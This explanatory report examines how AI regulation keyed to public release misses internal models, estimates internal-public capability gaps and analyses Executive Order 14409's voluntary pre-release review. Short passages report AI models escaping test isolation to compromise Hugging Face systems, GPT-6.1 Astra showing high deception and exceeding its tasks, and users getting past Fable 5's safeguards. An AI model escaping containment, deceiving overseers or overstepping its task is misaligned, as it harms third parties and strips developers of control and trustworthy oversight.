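# Unreleased AI models and security policy triggered by public release

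## What is a release-triggered policy, and what can it miss?

A release-triggered policy is a rule or government practice that takes effect when a developer makes an AI model available outside its own organisation, or a set time before then. Much of the regulation of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, works this way. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examined the main laws and bills of 2025 in California, New York, Washington and the European Union, and found that they focus on models that outsiders can use. But a model usually exists for weeks or months before release, and some models are never released. The developer can use an unreleased model internally the whole time.

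"Release" here means making a model available either to the public or to selected outside organisations, which the industry calls trusted partners. An internal model is a working model that only its developer can use.

### One model, from training to release

A model begins as a training run, in which computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text or completes tasks well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. During the run, the developer saves versions of the model called checkpoints, which staff can test or use long before training ends. Engineers then spend more weeks teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, making it cheaper to run and improving it on important tasks. Meanwhile, the company's own programmers and researchers may already rely on it. This is called internal use, or "internal deployment" in much of the literature. The company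 may next give access to trusted partners, and then to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides this path into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

One example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) found in Anthropic's documents that staff had an early version from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave it to a small set of cybersecurity partners. It did not plan a general release because it believed broad access would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers.

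When a release-triggered rule first applies depends on how its drafters define release. A rule tied to any outside access would have applied to Mythos Preview from about 7 April, six weeks after staff got the model. California and New York use this kind of trigger for their public transparency reports, since both define deployment as making a model available to a third party. A rule tied to general sale would not have applied to Mythos Preview at all. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, provides for voluntary government testing for up to 30 days before a model goes to trusted partners. If the order had existed that spring, the testing period would have started on 8 March at the earliest, twelve days into internal use.

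A policy can also take effect before release. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, included both kinds of trigger. OpenAI committed not to deploy a model with "High" capability until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model with "Critical" capability, it required safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyber capability. Nobody outside the company could use Astra yet, so a policy triggered by release would not yet have applied to it.

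### Three kinds of unreleased model

Most internal models are due for release but have not been released yet. OpenAI, for example, announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. A release-triggered rule does eventually apply to a model like that, but late.

Other models go only to trusted partners, as Mythos Preview did. The public cannot use them, but they are no longer secret, and the partners can report what they find. Whether a rule applies to these models depends on its wording, as with the two triggers above.

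Some models are never meant to be released, so a policy triggered by release never applies to them. Google has had a coding assistant, trained on proprietary data, that only its own engineers could use. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request because they lack the safeguards of the public version. Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, describes a safe superintelligence as its one product. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) infer from this, in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, that the company will very likely keep every earlier system internal.

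A model can also move from one group to another. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The decision looks like appropriate caution, but it also meant that any duty triggered by the model's release would never apply.

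### Why lawmakers chose release

Kwon and Casper trace the choice to trigger duties at release to product law, which assumes that a firm develops a product before selling it, that harm comes from use by outsiders, and that duties should therefore begin when the product enters the market. They infer this from how the AI laws are structured, not from what legislators said, but the wording of the EU's AI Act fits their account. The Act relies on the concepts of "placing on the market" and "putting into service", which the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) calls "reasonably well-established in EU law".

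Release is also a public event with a clear date. It brings user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors, none of which depends on the developer's candour. Internal use produces no such signals and may have no clear starting date. A few engineers might try a checkpoint, then a team might come to depend on it, and later it might get permission to change the company's code. A regulator would struggle to say on which day the model was "deployed". If the rules applied too early in this process, ordinary experiments would require paperwork.

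Still, regulators in some other risky industries step in before a product reaches the market. Drug companies submit trial protocols to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, and nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) distinguishes drugs from bank products. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it ships because of something its maker does, but a bank's product can become dangerous overnight if the bank's internal processes fail, which is one reason regulators supervise the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI developers are more like banks. If they are right, the date a model goes on sale is a poor guide to when the risk starts.

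### Demonstrations, and who chooses them

Governments also respond to demonstrations of what a model can do or how its safeguards fail. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after a demonstration that users could get around their safeguards. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, a think-tank analysis from that summer, notes that the reported text of the order named those two models and no successors. Some reports suggested that a successor to Mythos finished training later in June.

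A public demonstration can trigger a policy even when the model has not been released, and it gives outsiders some warning. In 2025, OpenAI announced that a model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and withheld the model for months. But developers usually choose what to demonstrate and when. A developer has reason to show a great deal if it is courting customers or investors, and nothing if it wants to keep a research tool from its competitors.

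The cryptography announcement of December 2026 was more public-spirited than either, and just as voluntary. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had, over the preceding months, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reported that they will not publish their methods. There are good reasons for all of this, chiefly that defenders need time. But the developers and the government decided between them when the public would learn of the capability.

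A state with its own capability faces a starker version of the same decision, because showing the capability may deter a rival but also reveals what the rival should defend against. Stix and colleagues quote a comparison between advanced AI and wartime codebreaking, where the advantage came from how few people had the capability. If codebreakers advertise their success, the enemy will probably change its ciphers. A state's failure to demonstrate a capability is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't have one.

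### METR's argument

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised the safety policies of the leading developers, and the work of outside evaluators including itself, for centring on tests before public release. METR argued that possessing a powerful model, or using it privately, can endanger people who never use the product, and that a test just before release comes too late to prevent this. Such tests make sense for cars, toys and medical devices, where the main risk falls on the consumer, and would make sense for AI if most of the risk came from malicious customers or mass adoption. METR wanted developers of powerful AI to have strong security long before they have a product to sell, as laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens must.

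A developer can end the risk from outside users by taking a model off the market, and the risk from internal use by stopping that use. On this view, the risk created by training is harder to end, because someone can steal the weights as soon as they exist, even if nobody is running the model.

METR acknowledged that testing before release was probably necessary, though not sufficient, and that keeping a model secret gives some protection against theft. It asked for tests of dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, forecasts of capabilities before training, stronger security and monitoring, and published policies on how developers handle unreleased models.

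The argument established that harm before release was possible, but did little to establish how likely it was. At least one developer has since gone further than METR asked. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Scrutiny would then take place during training, although OpenAI was still developing the framework.

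### The routes to harm

METR named three sources of risk from AI models: theft, misuse by insiders, and models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Later work adds the automation of AI research, and governments also have to consider being surprised by a rival. All five risks can arise without a public release, but they differ in how early they can arise and how strong the evidence for them is.

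A model can be stolen as soon as there is a checkpoint worth taking. A rival that steals only public models stays months behind, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), so it must steal an internal one to catch up. America First Policy Institute adds that the thief would then have better cyber capabilities than the government and companies trying to keep it out. Delaney and colleagues, however, think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. Keeping a model secret therefore seems to increase the damage from a successful theft more than its likelihood. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney consider the industry's security likely insufficient against nation-states. AI Frontiers also cites a 2023 breach in which a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers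 design models. A foreign developer with a stolen training method can build a powerful model of its own, and rules about the original model would not apply to it.

Staff can misuse a model once they have access to it. Far fewer people can use an internal model than a public one, which lowers the risk, but those few may have a more capable model, and perhaps a helpful-only version of it. Delaney and colleagues break the risk into means, motive and opportunity, all of which must be present, and internal use mostly adds to the means and the opportunity. Tests at release do little to address this risk because they measure the safeguards on the version customers will get, and those safeguards don't apply to an employee using the helpful-only version.

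A model can act against its developer's wishes while still in training or testing. This was the most speculative of METR's routes in early 2025, but it now has the clearest example. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so the episode is weak evidence of how a finished product would behave, but reasonable evidence of what can happen during development. In another case, OpenAI's head of safety systems said that GPT-6.1 Astra had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do. Cancelling the release protected customers from those traits, but OpenAI decides separately what the model may do inside the company,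 and no release-triggered rule covers that decision.

The automation of AI research takes effect more slowly. A developer uses its best internal model to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for the next one. If the help is substantial, the next model arrives sooner and helps more. The developer's lead grows while outsiders cannot see the model that produces it, and the better the model, the less reason the developer has to sell it to competitors. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, which would make selling access to models look like a minor business by comparison. They also worry that a flawed model could pass on its flaws to the successor it helps to build.

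This is an argument from incentives, and Stix and colleagues admit that public evidence about internal use is thin. There are signs that the first step is under way. America First Policy Institute cites Anthropic's report that its output of production code per staff member in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the average before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80% of that code. Coding is only part of research, so the figure doesn't show how much faster the next model will arrive. Developers also still need revenue, which gives them a continuing reason to release models.

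The remaining route, in which a rival gains a capability and gives no warning, may matter most to a state. The cryptographic weaknesses had always been present in the underlying mathematics, so any developer with a good enough model could have found them. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves noted that American labs "are not the only research labs". Because the two companies reported the weaknesses, the US government could urge a faster move to newer standards that do not share them. If a foreign laboratory had found them first and told only its own government, there would have been no release to review, and quite possibly no theft, rogue employee or malfunction to detect. A domestic rule could not have compelled that laboratory to report the discovery, whatever trigger lawmakers had chosen.

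## How far ahead of public models are the ones developers keep internal?

No one outside the developers seems to have measured this lead systematically. In the two cases with reasonably good dates, the public waited about three and a half to five months for a comparable capability, and longer for the parts that the developer considered dangerous. Two cases are a very small sample, and the developers chose which dates to publish.

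These figures describe the internal-public gap, the time between a developer first having a capability internally and the public being able to use it. Either the developer's own release or a rival's can close the gap.

### The mathematics-olympiad model

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The model solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*. It worked under the rules for human contestants, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet.

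The capability was new when OpenAI announced it. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that laboratory staff usually know the frontier "months before anyone else", but that this result was brand new. Alexander Wei, who worked on the model, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that the ideas had started to come together perhaps six months earlier and that the last push took a couple of months. The announcement is therefore a fair starting date, though earlier versions may have been nearly as good.

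Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company did not plan to release a model this good at mathematics "for many months". A contributor to a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, inferred that GPT-5, which was due soon, might be well behind OpenAI's internal models. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reported that Jerry Tworek, an OpenAI researcher, thought a release was possible by the end of the year.

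By 27 November at the latest, a little over four months after OpenAI's announcement, the public had an equivalent from a rival. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published the weights of a mathematics model that anyone could download and run. With extra computing time, the model achieved a gold-medal score on the same olympiad, as Willison (2025) noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which its *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025) called the company's strongest model yet for mathematics and science. OpenAI took just under five months to release what it had if GPT-5.2 matched the olympiad model, and longer if it didn't.

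### Claude Mythos Preview

The dates for Mythos Preview are more exact because Anthropic published them in the model's *System Card* (2026), a long safety report. Early signs in training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, so the model must have existed in some form before then.

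Only partners had access to Mythos Preview after its announcement on 7 April. The public got its first Mythos-class model on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. That was fifteen weeks after internal use began. Public access lasted three days. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic restored access on 1 July (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), eighteen weeks after staff first had Mythos Preview.

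Anthropic released Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5, a version for partners that uses the same underlying model. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 either refuses requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry or passes them to a weaker model. The public could therefore use most of the new model's capabilities in June, but not the hacking skill that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

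Part of that skill became public by 1 September, 27 weeks after staff got Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that all Fable 5.1 users can look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic still limited Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, to vetted people and organisations.

Commentators have measured this gap differently. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) put it at less than three months, from the decision to restrict Mythos to the release of Fable 5. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on a blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put it at "4 months and counting" from the start of internal use, since the public still didn't have Mythos itself. The longer count seems more useful for security policy, because a government worried about hacking needs to know when the hacking skill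 first existed, and the release date of a version that refuses to hack doesn't show that.

### Two gaps with no end date yet

For other cases, only some of the dates are known. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its capability index on 28 October 2026, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, when Google had opened the model only to selected users. The ranking does not show how long Google's own staff had already had it.

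In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about spaces that resemble a four-dimensional sphere. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) describes six papers dated 4 December, with the main result proved in the proof-checking language Lean. Mathematicians can check the proof without access to the model. The cryptographic weaknesses announced the next day also came from unreleased models.

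| Model | First known internal use or result | Announced or shown | Comparable public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | 27 November 2025 (DeepSeek); perhaps 11 December 2025 (GPT-5.2) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 for most abilities; part of its cyber skill by 1 September |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Before 28 October 2026 | By 28 October 2026 | Not yet on 28 October |
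| OpenAI's Poincaré model | By 4 December 2026 | 4 December 2026 | Not yet on 4 December |

### How much capability fits into a gap

A gap in months matters more when models improve faster. METR measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

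Suppose a developer releases every model g months after first having it, so today's internal model will become public in g months. If public models stay on METR's trend, in which their time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that horizon will have grown by a factor of 2^(g/3.6) by then. Today's internal model is therefore already ahead by that factor. METR found that the best public models could do tasks of up to 27 hours, which gives the following figures.

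| Gap | Internal lead if task length doubles every 3.6 months | Internal time horizon if the public best is 27 hours | Internal lead if task length doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.3 times | 35 hours | 1.1 times |
| Four months | 2.2 times | 58 hours | 1.5 times |
| Six months | 3.2 times | 86 hours | 1.8 times |

The last column uses the pace that AI Frontiers cited in August 2025. At that pace, a four-month release delay meant that a developer's internal model was 1.5 times as good as its public one. At the current pace, the same delay makes it more than twice as good. A developer can therefore pull further ahead of what the public can see without changing its release schedule.

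The calculation assumes that the model does not improve between first internal use and release, but it usually does. Tworek promised the public a "much better version" of the olympiad model and explained that public releases need a lot of polish, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a "much better version" of its Olympic math gold model*. When a model improves before release, the calculation overstates what the developer had at the start. It understates what the developer had if there was a better model that the developer never planned to release.

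The formula also assumes smooth progress, which makes it a poor guide to when a model will cross a particular capability threshold. For the six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it gives a lead of only 1.3 times. But Anthropic judged the model a larger jump than most of its releases, and found that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own.

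The doubling time looks fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, which would put the lead from a four-month gap between 2.0 and 2.4 times. The time horizons were less certain, and one kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that affects all models equally would change the hours in the table but not the leads, which are ratios. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time.

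Estimates for a single model are much less reliable than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a difference of over a year of progress at the current pace. METR has since added longer tasks, which should help, but an outsider with a day's access to an internal model might still struggle to tell whether it was four months ahead of public models.

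The most serious doubt is whether time horizons reflect real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not affect the formula, but Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted. The lead in everyday research work is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests.

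METR's own results also support this for tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none useful. The formula therefore works best for coding, mathematics and perhaps hacking, where a computer can check the answer. Those skills matter a great deal for security, but AI research also requires others.

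### The cases outsiders never hear about

All the dated cases come from developers that decided to announce something. OpenAI had an impressive result to show, and Anthropic wanted partners to help fix software flaws. If a developer quietly used a strong model for research and then replaced it with a better one, the public would have no dates for that model.

The direction of this bias is unclear. Developers may announce their most striking results unusually early, which would make the known gaps longer than normal. But averaging only the completed gaps leaves out models that are still internal, including any that stay internal for years, which could make the average too short. Models that are never released, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, have no gap to measure.

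In July 2025, a staff member at the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal language models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to AI Frontiers. The leak suggests that announcements cover a small share of the models that exist, though some of these may have been minor variants and the number does not show how capable they were.

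Broader estimates give only loose ranges. AI Frontiers wrote that the models behind the main chatbots each spend "months" inside the company before release, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* gives a period of weeks or months. The nearest thing to a systematic estimate is of Anthropic's rate of progress, which Mowshowitz (2026) discussed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, using its models' scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. An earlier estimate had put recent progress at about 1.7 times its previous rate, and adding newer data, including internal models, raised this to about 1.9 times. Mowshowitz argued that the pattern in public models alone could still be explained as a single jump at Mythos followed by normal progress.

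That comparison shows that public data can hide an acceleration, but not how many months ahead internal models are. The evidence that might show this is confidential. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. That is a fair commercial concern, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

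### Why developers hold models back, and why they release them

A developer that releases a model that is good at AI research shares that advantage with rivals. The AI Futures Project points out in its essay that competitors can use a public model to automate their own research, or train their models on its outputs (distillation).

Anthropic has acted on this concern. When it launched Fable 5, it secretly made the model less helpful to people building advanced AI. After developers objected angrily, Anthropic changed the policy. The model now tells users when it refuses such a request or hands it to a weaker model. Anthropic still sells Fable 5 to the public but withholds the use that would help competitors most.

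Mythos Preview probably gave Anthropic only a modest research advantage when it first appeared. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that staff credited the model with several large contributions in the first weeks, but that these did not hold up when Anthropic looked more closely. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. By October, METR estimated that capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as before, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase. If that is right, the reason to keep a model internal became considerably stronger within eight months.

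Safety work also delays release. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the model's safeguards. Cost is another reason to wait, because a developer can run an expensive model for a few hundred researchers long before it can afford to run it for millions of customers. Fable 5 cost users about half as much as Mythos Preview, and Fable 5.1 matched Fable 5 on coding benchmarks at roughly half the cost per task.

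However, developers need revenue, and customers can leave for a better model. DeepSeek's olympiad score shows how quickly a secret can lose its value once a rival catches up. Competition was especially intense in late 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Fable 5, and Google released four models in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

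Frequent releases do not prove that the gap between internal and public models is short. A company could release a model every month and still use each one internally for half a year first. Competition limits how far a company's public models can fall behind its rivals' public models, but if every leading developer holds back by a similar amount, none of them loses customers as a result.

Developers can also release a model in versions, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos, so that they can sell some of its skills and withhold others. Competition should then keep public models within a few months of internal ones on the skills that ordinary customers pay for. But it puts much less pressure on developers to release the skills that matter most to security agencies, such as hacking and AI research, because they can sell the model without them.

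## What does US national security policy see before a release?

The main US arrangement for examining frontier models before release is voluntary. Under it, the government can examine a model for up to 30 days just before other outsiders first get access. A developer can bring officials in earlier, but if it plans no release, the 30-day period never starts.

The arrangement comes from section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

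### Section 3, clause by clause

The order gave several departments until 1 August to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, in consultation with White House officials and the civilian cybersecurity agency.

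Only cyber skill counts towards the threshold, so a model would not qualify just because it could greatly speed up its developer's research or help someone make a biological weapon.

The threshold is secret, and agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Publishing it would reveal to foreign laboratories which skills worry US agencies, but while it stays secret, people outside the process cannot tell which models the order covers.

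The next clause lets developers consult the government on whether models "under development" are covered. It is the only part of section 3 that can apply long before a release. A developer could ask about a checkpoint partway through training, or about a model it never intends to sell. Developers have some reason to ask, because they cannot look up the threshold. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that companies wanted to know early whether their models were likely to be covered.

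However, the clause leaves it to the developer to make first contact. Even if the NSA director finds that a model is covered, the developer has no duty to hand it over. It is also unclear whether a finished model that staff use every day is still "under development".

Under the access clause, a developer may give the government a covered model for "up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer chooses the release date. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that hands over its model a week before that date still takes part. The word "other" implies that the government is itself the first trusted partner. The period ends when partners such as a bank or a power company get the model, even if the public has to wait much longer.

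Many accounts of the order are unclear on this point. For example, an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) described vetting for up to a month before "public release". The difference can be large. For Anthropic's Mythos-class models, a thirty-day period ending at the public release would have begun on 10 May, more than a month after partners got Mythos Preview.

Developers can also choose the trusted partners together with the government, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

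Section 3 ends by barring officials from treating it as authority for mandatory licensing or any other requirement to get permission before developing or releasing a model. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concluded that the government has no veto over launches and that developers keep control of their timing. But the limit applies only to section 3. Other powers over AI models remain unchanged, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

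An earlier draft would have given officials a review period of 90 days. Trump postponed signing it in May because he worried that the policy would weaken America's technological lead, and the version he later signed cut the period to 30 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports the cut and quotes Politico calling it "the AI industry's latest victory". If the draft counted from the same point, the 90 days before Mythos Preview went to partners would have begun on 7 January, seven weeks before Anthropic's own staff got an early version.

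The order built on existing agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements by OpenAI and Anthropic to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after public release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Those agreements also centre on public release. The order mainly adds a classified evaluation by national security agencies.

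The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also noted that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems would give attackers a new target. This risk of early access grows with the number of unreleased models the government holds.

### Three invented models

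Suppose a developer has three models, all above the NSA's threshold, and is willing to give the government the full 30 days whenever the order provides for it. Staff start using each model on 1 March.

The developer releases one model to the public on 30 May, after 90 days of internal use. The order has no rule for a developer that skips the partner stage, but officials would presumably count back from the public release. The government's access would then start on 30 April, after staff had used the model for 60 days. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks the best models can do grows by almost half in that time. A review in May can still influence the release, but it is too late to prevent a theft of the weights in March.

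Another model goes only to twenty cybersecurity companies, also on 30 May. Under the order's text, the government again gets access from 30 April, and it may help choose the companies. If the access period ended at public release, as in many press accounts, this model would have no such period.

The developer keeps the last model for its own research and uses it for two years. Because no release is planned, there is no date to count back from, and the government gets no access period. The developer may ask whether the model is covered, and the NSA director may say that it is, but the order sets out no further step after that. If the model helps build a successor that the developer releases, officials can examine the successor for 30 days without ever seeing the earlier model.

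| Invented model | Staff use begins | First outside access | Government access period begins | Internal use before that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public release | 1 March | 30 May | 30 April | 60 days |
| Trusted partners only | 1 March | 30 May | 30 April | 60 days |
| Never released | 1 March | None | Never | Two years |

Early consultation could improve all three cases. If the developer asked on 1 March whether its models were covered, officials would presumably need to run the classified tests or see results from them. They would then learn two months earlier that the first two models existed and roughly how well those models could hack. They would also learn about the third model, which they otherwise would not. So the order can work much better than the access period suggests, if the developer is candid. The order does not require anyone to publish these consultations, so outsiders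 cannot tell how often they happen.

Release plans also change. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it. A full 30-day period would have started between 1 September and 1 October, depending on the planned release date. When OpenAI confirmed the cancellation on 28 September, the government could have had the model for almost four weeks or been about to receive it. The order does not specify whether access continues after a cancellation.

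### The unpublished August framework

The order left the details to a framework that officials were to design with developers. The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete, and went through it the next day with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The administration declined to publish it, although the order classifies only the benchmarking process. An official told Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" something because it was unclassified. On 9 September a group of advocates was still asking Trump to release the framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

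Information about its contents therefore comes mainly from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. "Closed-source" means that the developer does not release the weights. The framework reportedly does not clearly define the other two conditions, which sound broader than the order's cyber threshold. Officials could use this latitude to include models with dangerous skills in biology or to exclude almost any model.

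These accounts include no official explanation for the exclusion of open-weight models. The framework reportedly includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models once they are out, which suggests that the administration wanted to reassure the people who build on them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pointed out that the exclusion leaves out the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases of the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But those companies were unlikely to give the US government unreleased models under any voluntary scheme, so the exclusion matters more for American open-weight models. Such a model is as secret as any other until its developer publishes the weights, and nobody can recall it afterwards, so the argument for examining it before release is stronger than for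 a closed model.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, rather than early checkpoints. The press accounts include no reason for this either, but a sensible one is that tests on an early checkpoint could miss some of the final model's skills and would show little about whether users can get around its safeguards. Users getting around safeguards was the problem with Fable 5 in June, and officials could have tested for it only on a nearly finished version.

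However, this preference works against the order's clause on models "under development" and encourages developers to wait until staff have used a model for weeks or months. Officials can test whether an unfinished model is able to break into a computer system. They could run a short cyber test when staff first get access, and test the safeguards shortly before launch.

During the 30-day review, models would reportedly be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. The most surprising reported provision is that "employees would be limited from accessing models", in Axios' words. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own employees, which seems the likeliest reading. The reason is again unstated, but the order calls for protection against insiders and cyberattacks while the government has access.

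If Nolan's reading is right, this is the only part of the framework that affects internal use. Even then, it would apply only in the last few weeks before a release, and only to developers that take part. In the example above, staff could use the first model freely for 60 days and then face limits for 30. The rule might even discourage early submission, because a developer whose researchers depend on a model loses more by handing it over for 30 days than for five. A developer that never plans to release the model loses nothing.

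It is also hard to say who does the reviewing. In August Axios reported that various officials would take part, with no single office in charge. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that by October the Commerce Department was managing the voluntary reviews and had already used them for leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The two accounts may describe different parts of one process. At least three leading developers have taken part, so the worry that nobody would volunteer has not come true.

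Both supporters and opponents of stronger regulation have objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the process a "de facto licensing regime". Both have a point, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, while companies not invited to the August meeting did not know what the framework contained, which makes it hard for smaller developers to volunteer.

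### Interventions in particular releases

Before the framework existed, the government had already stepped into two launches. Neither intervention followed the order's procedure.

Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came three days after their release, when officials found ways around the safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, called this the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind. The concern was that users could get Fable 5 to help with restricted cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software.

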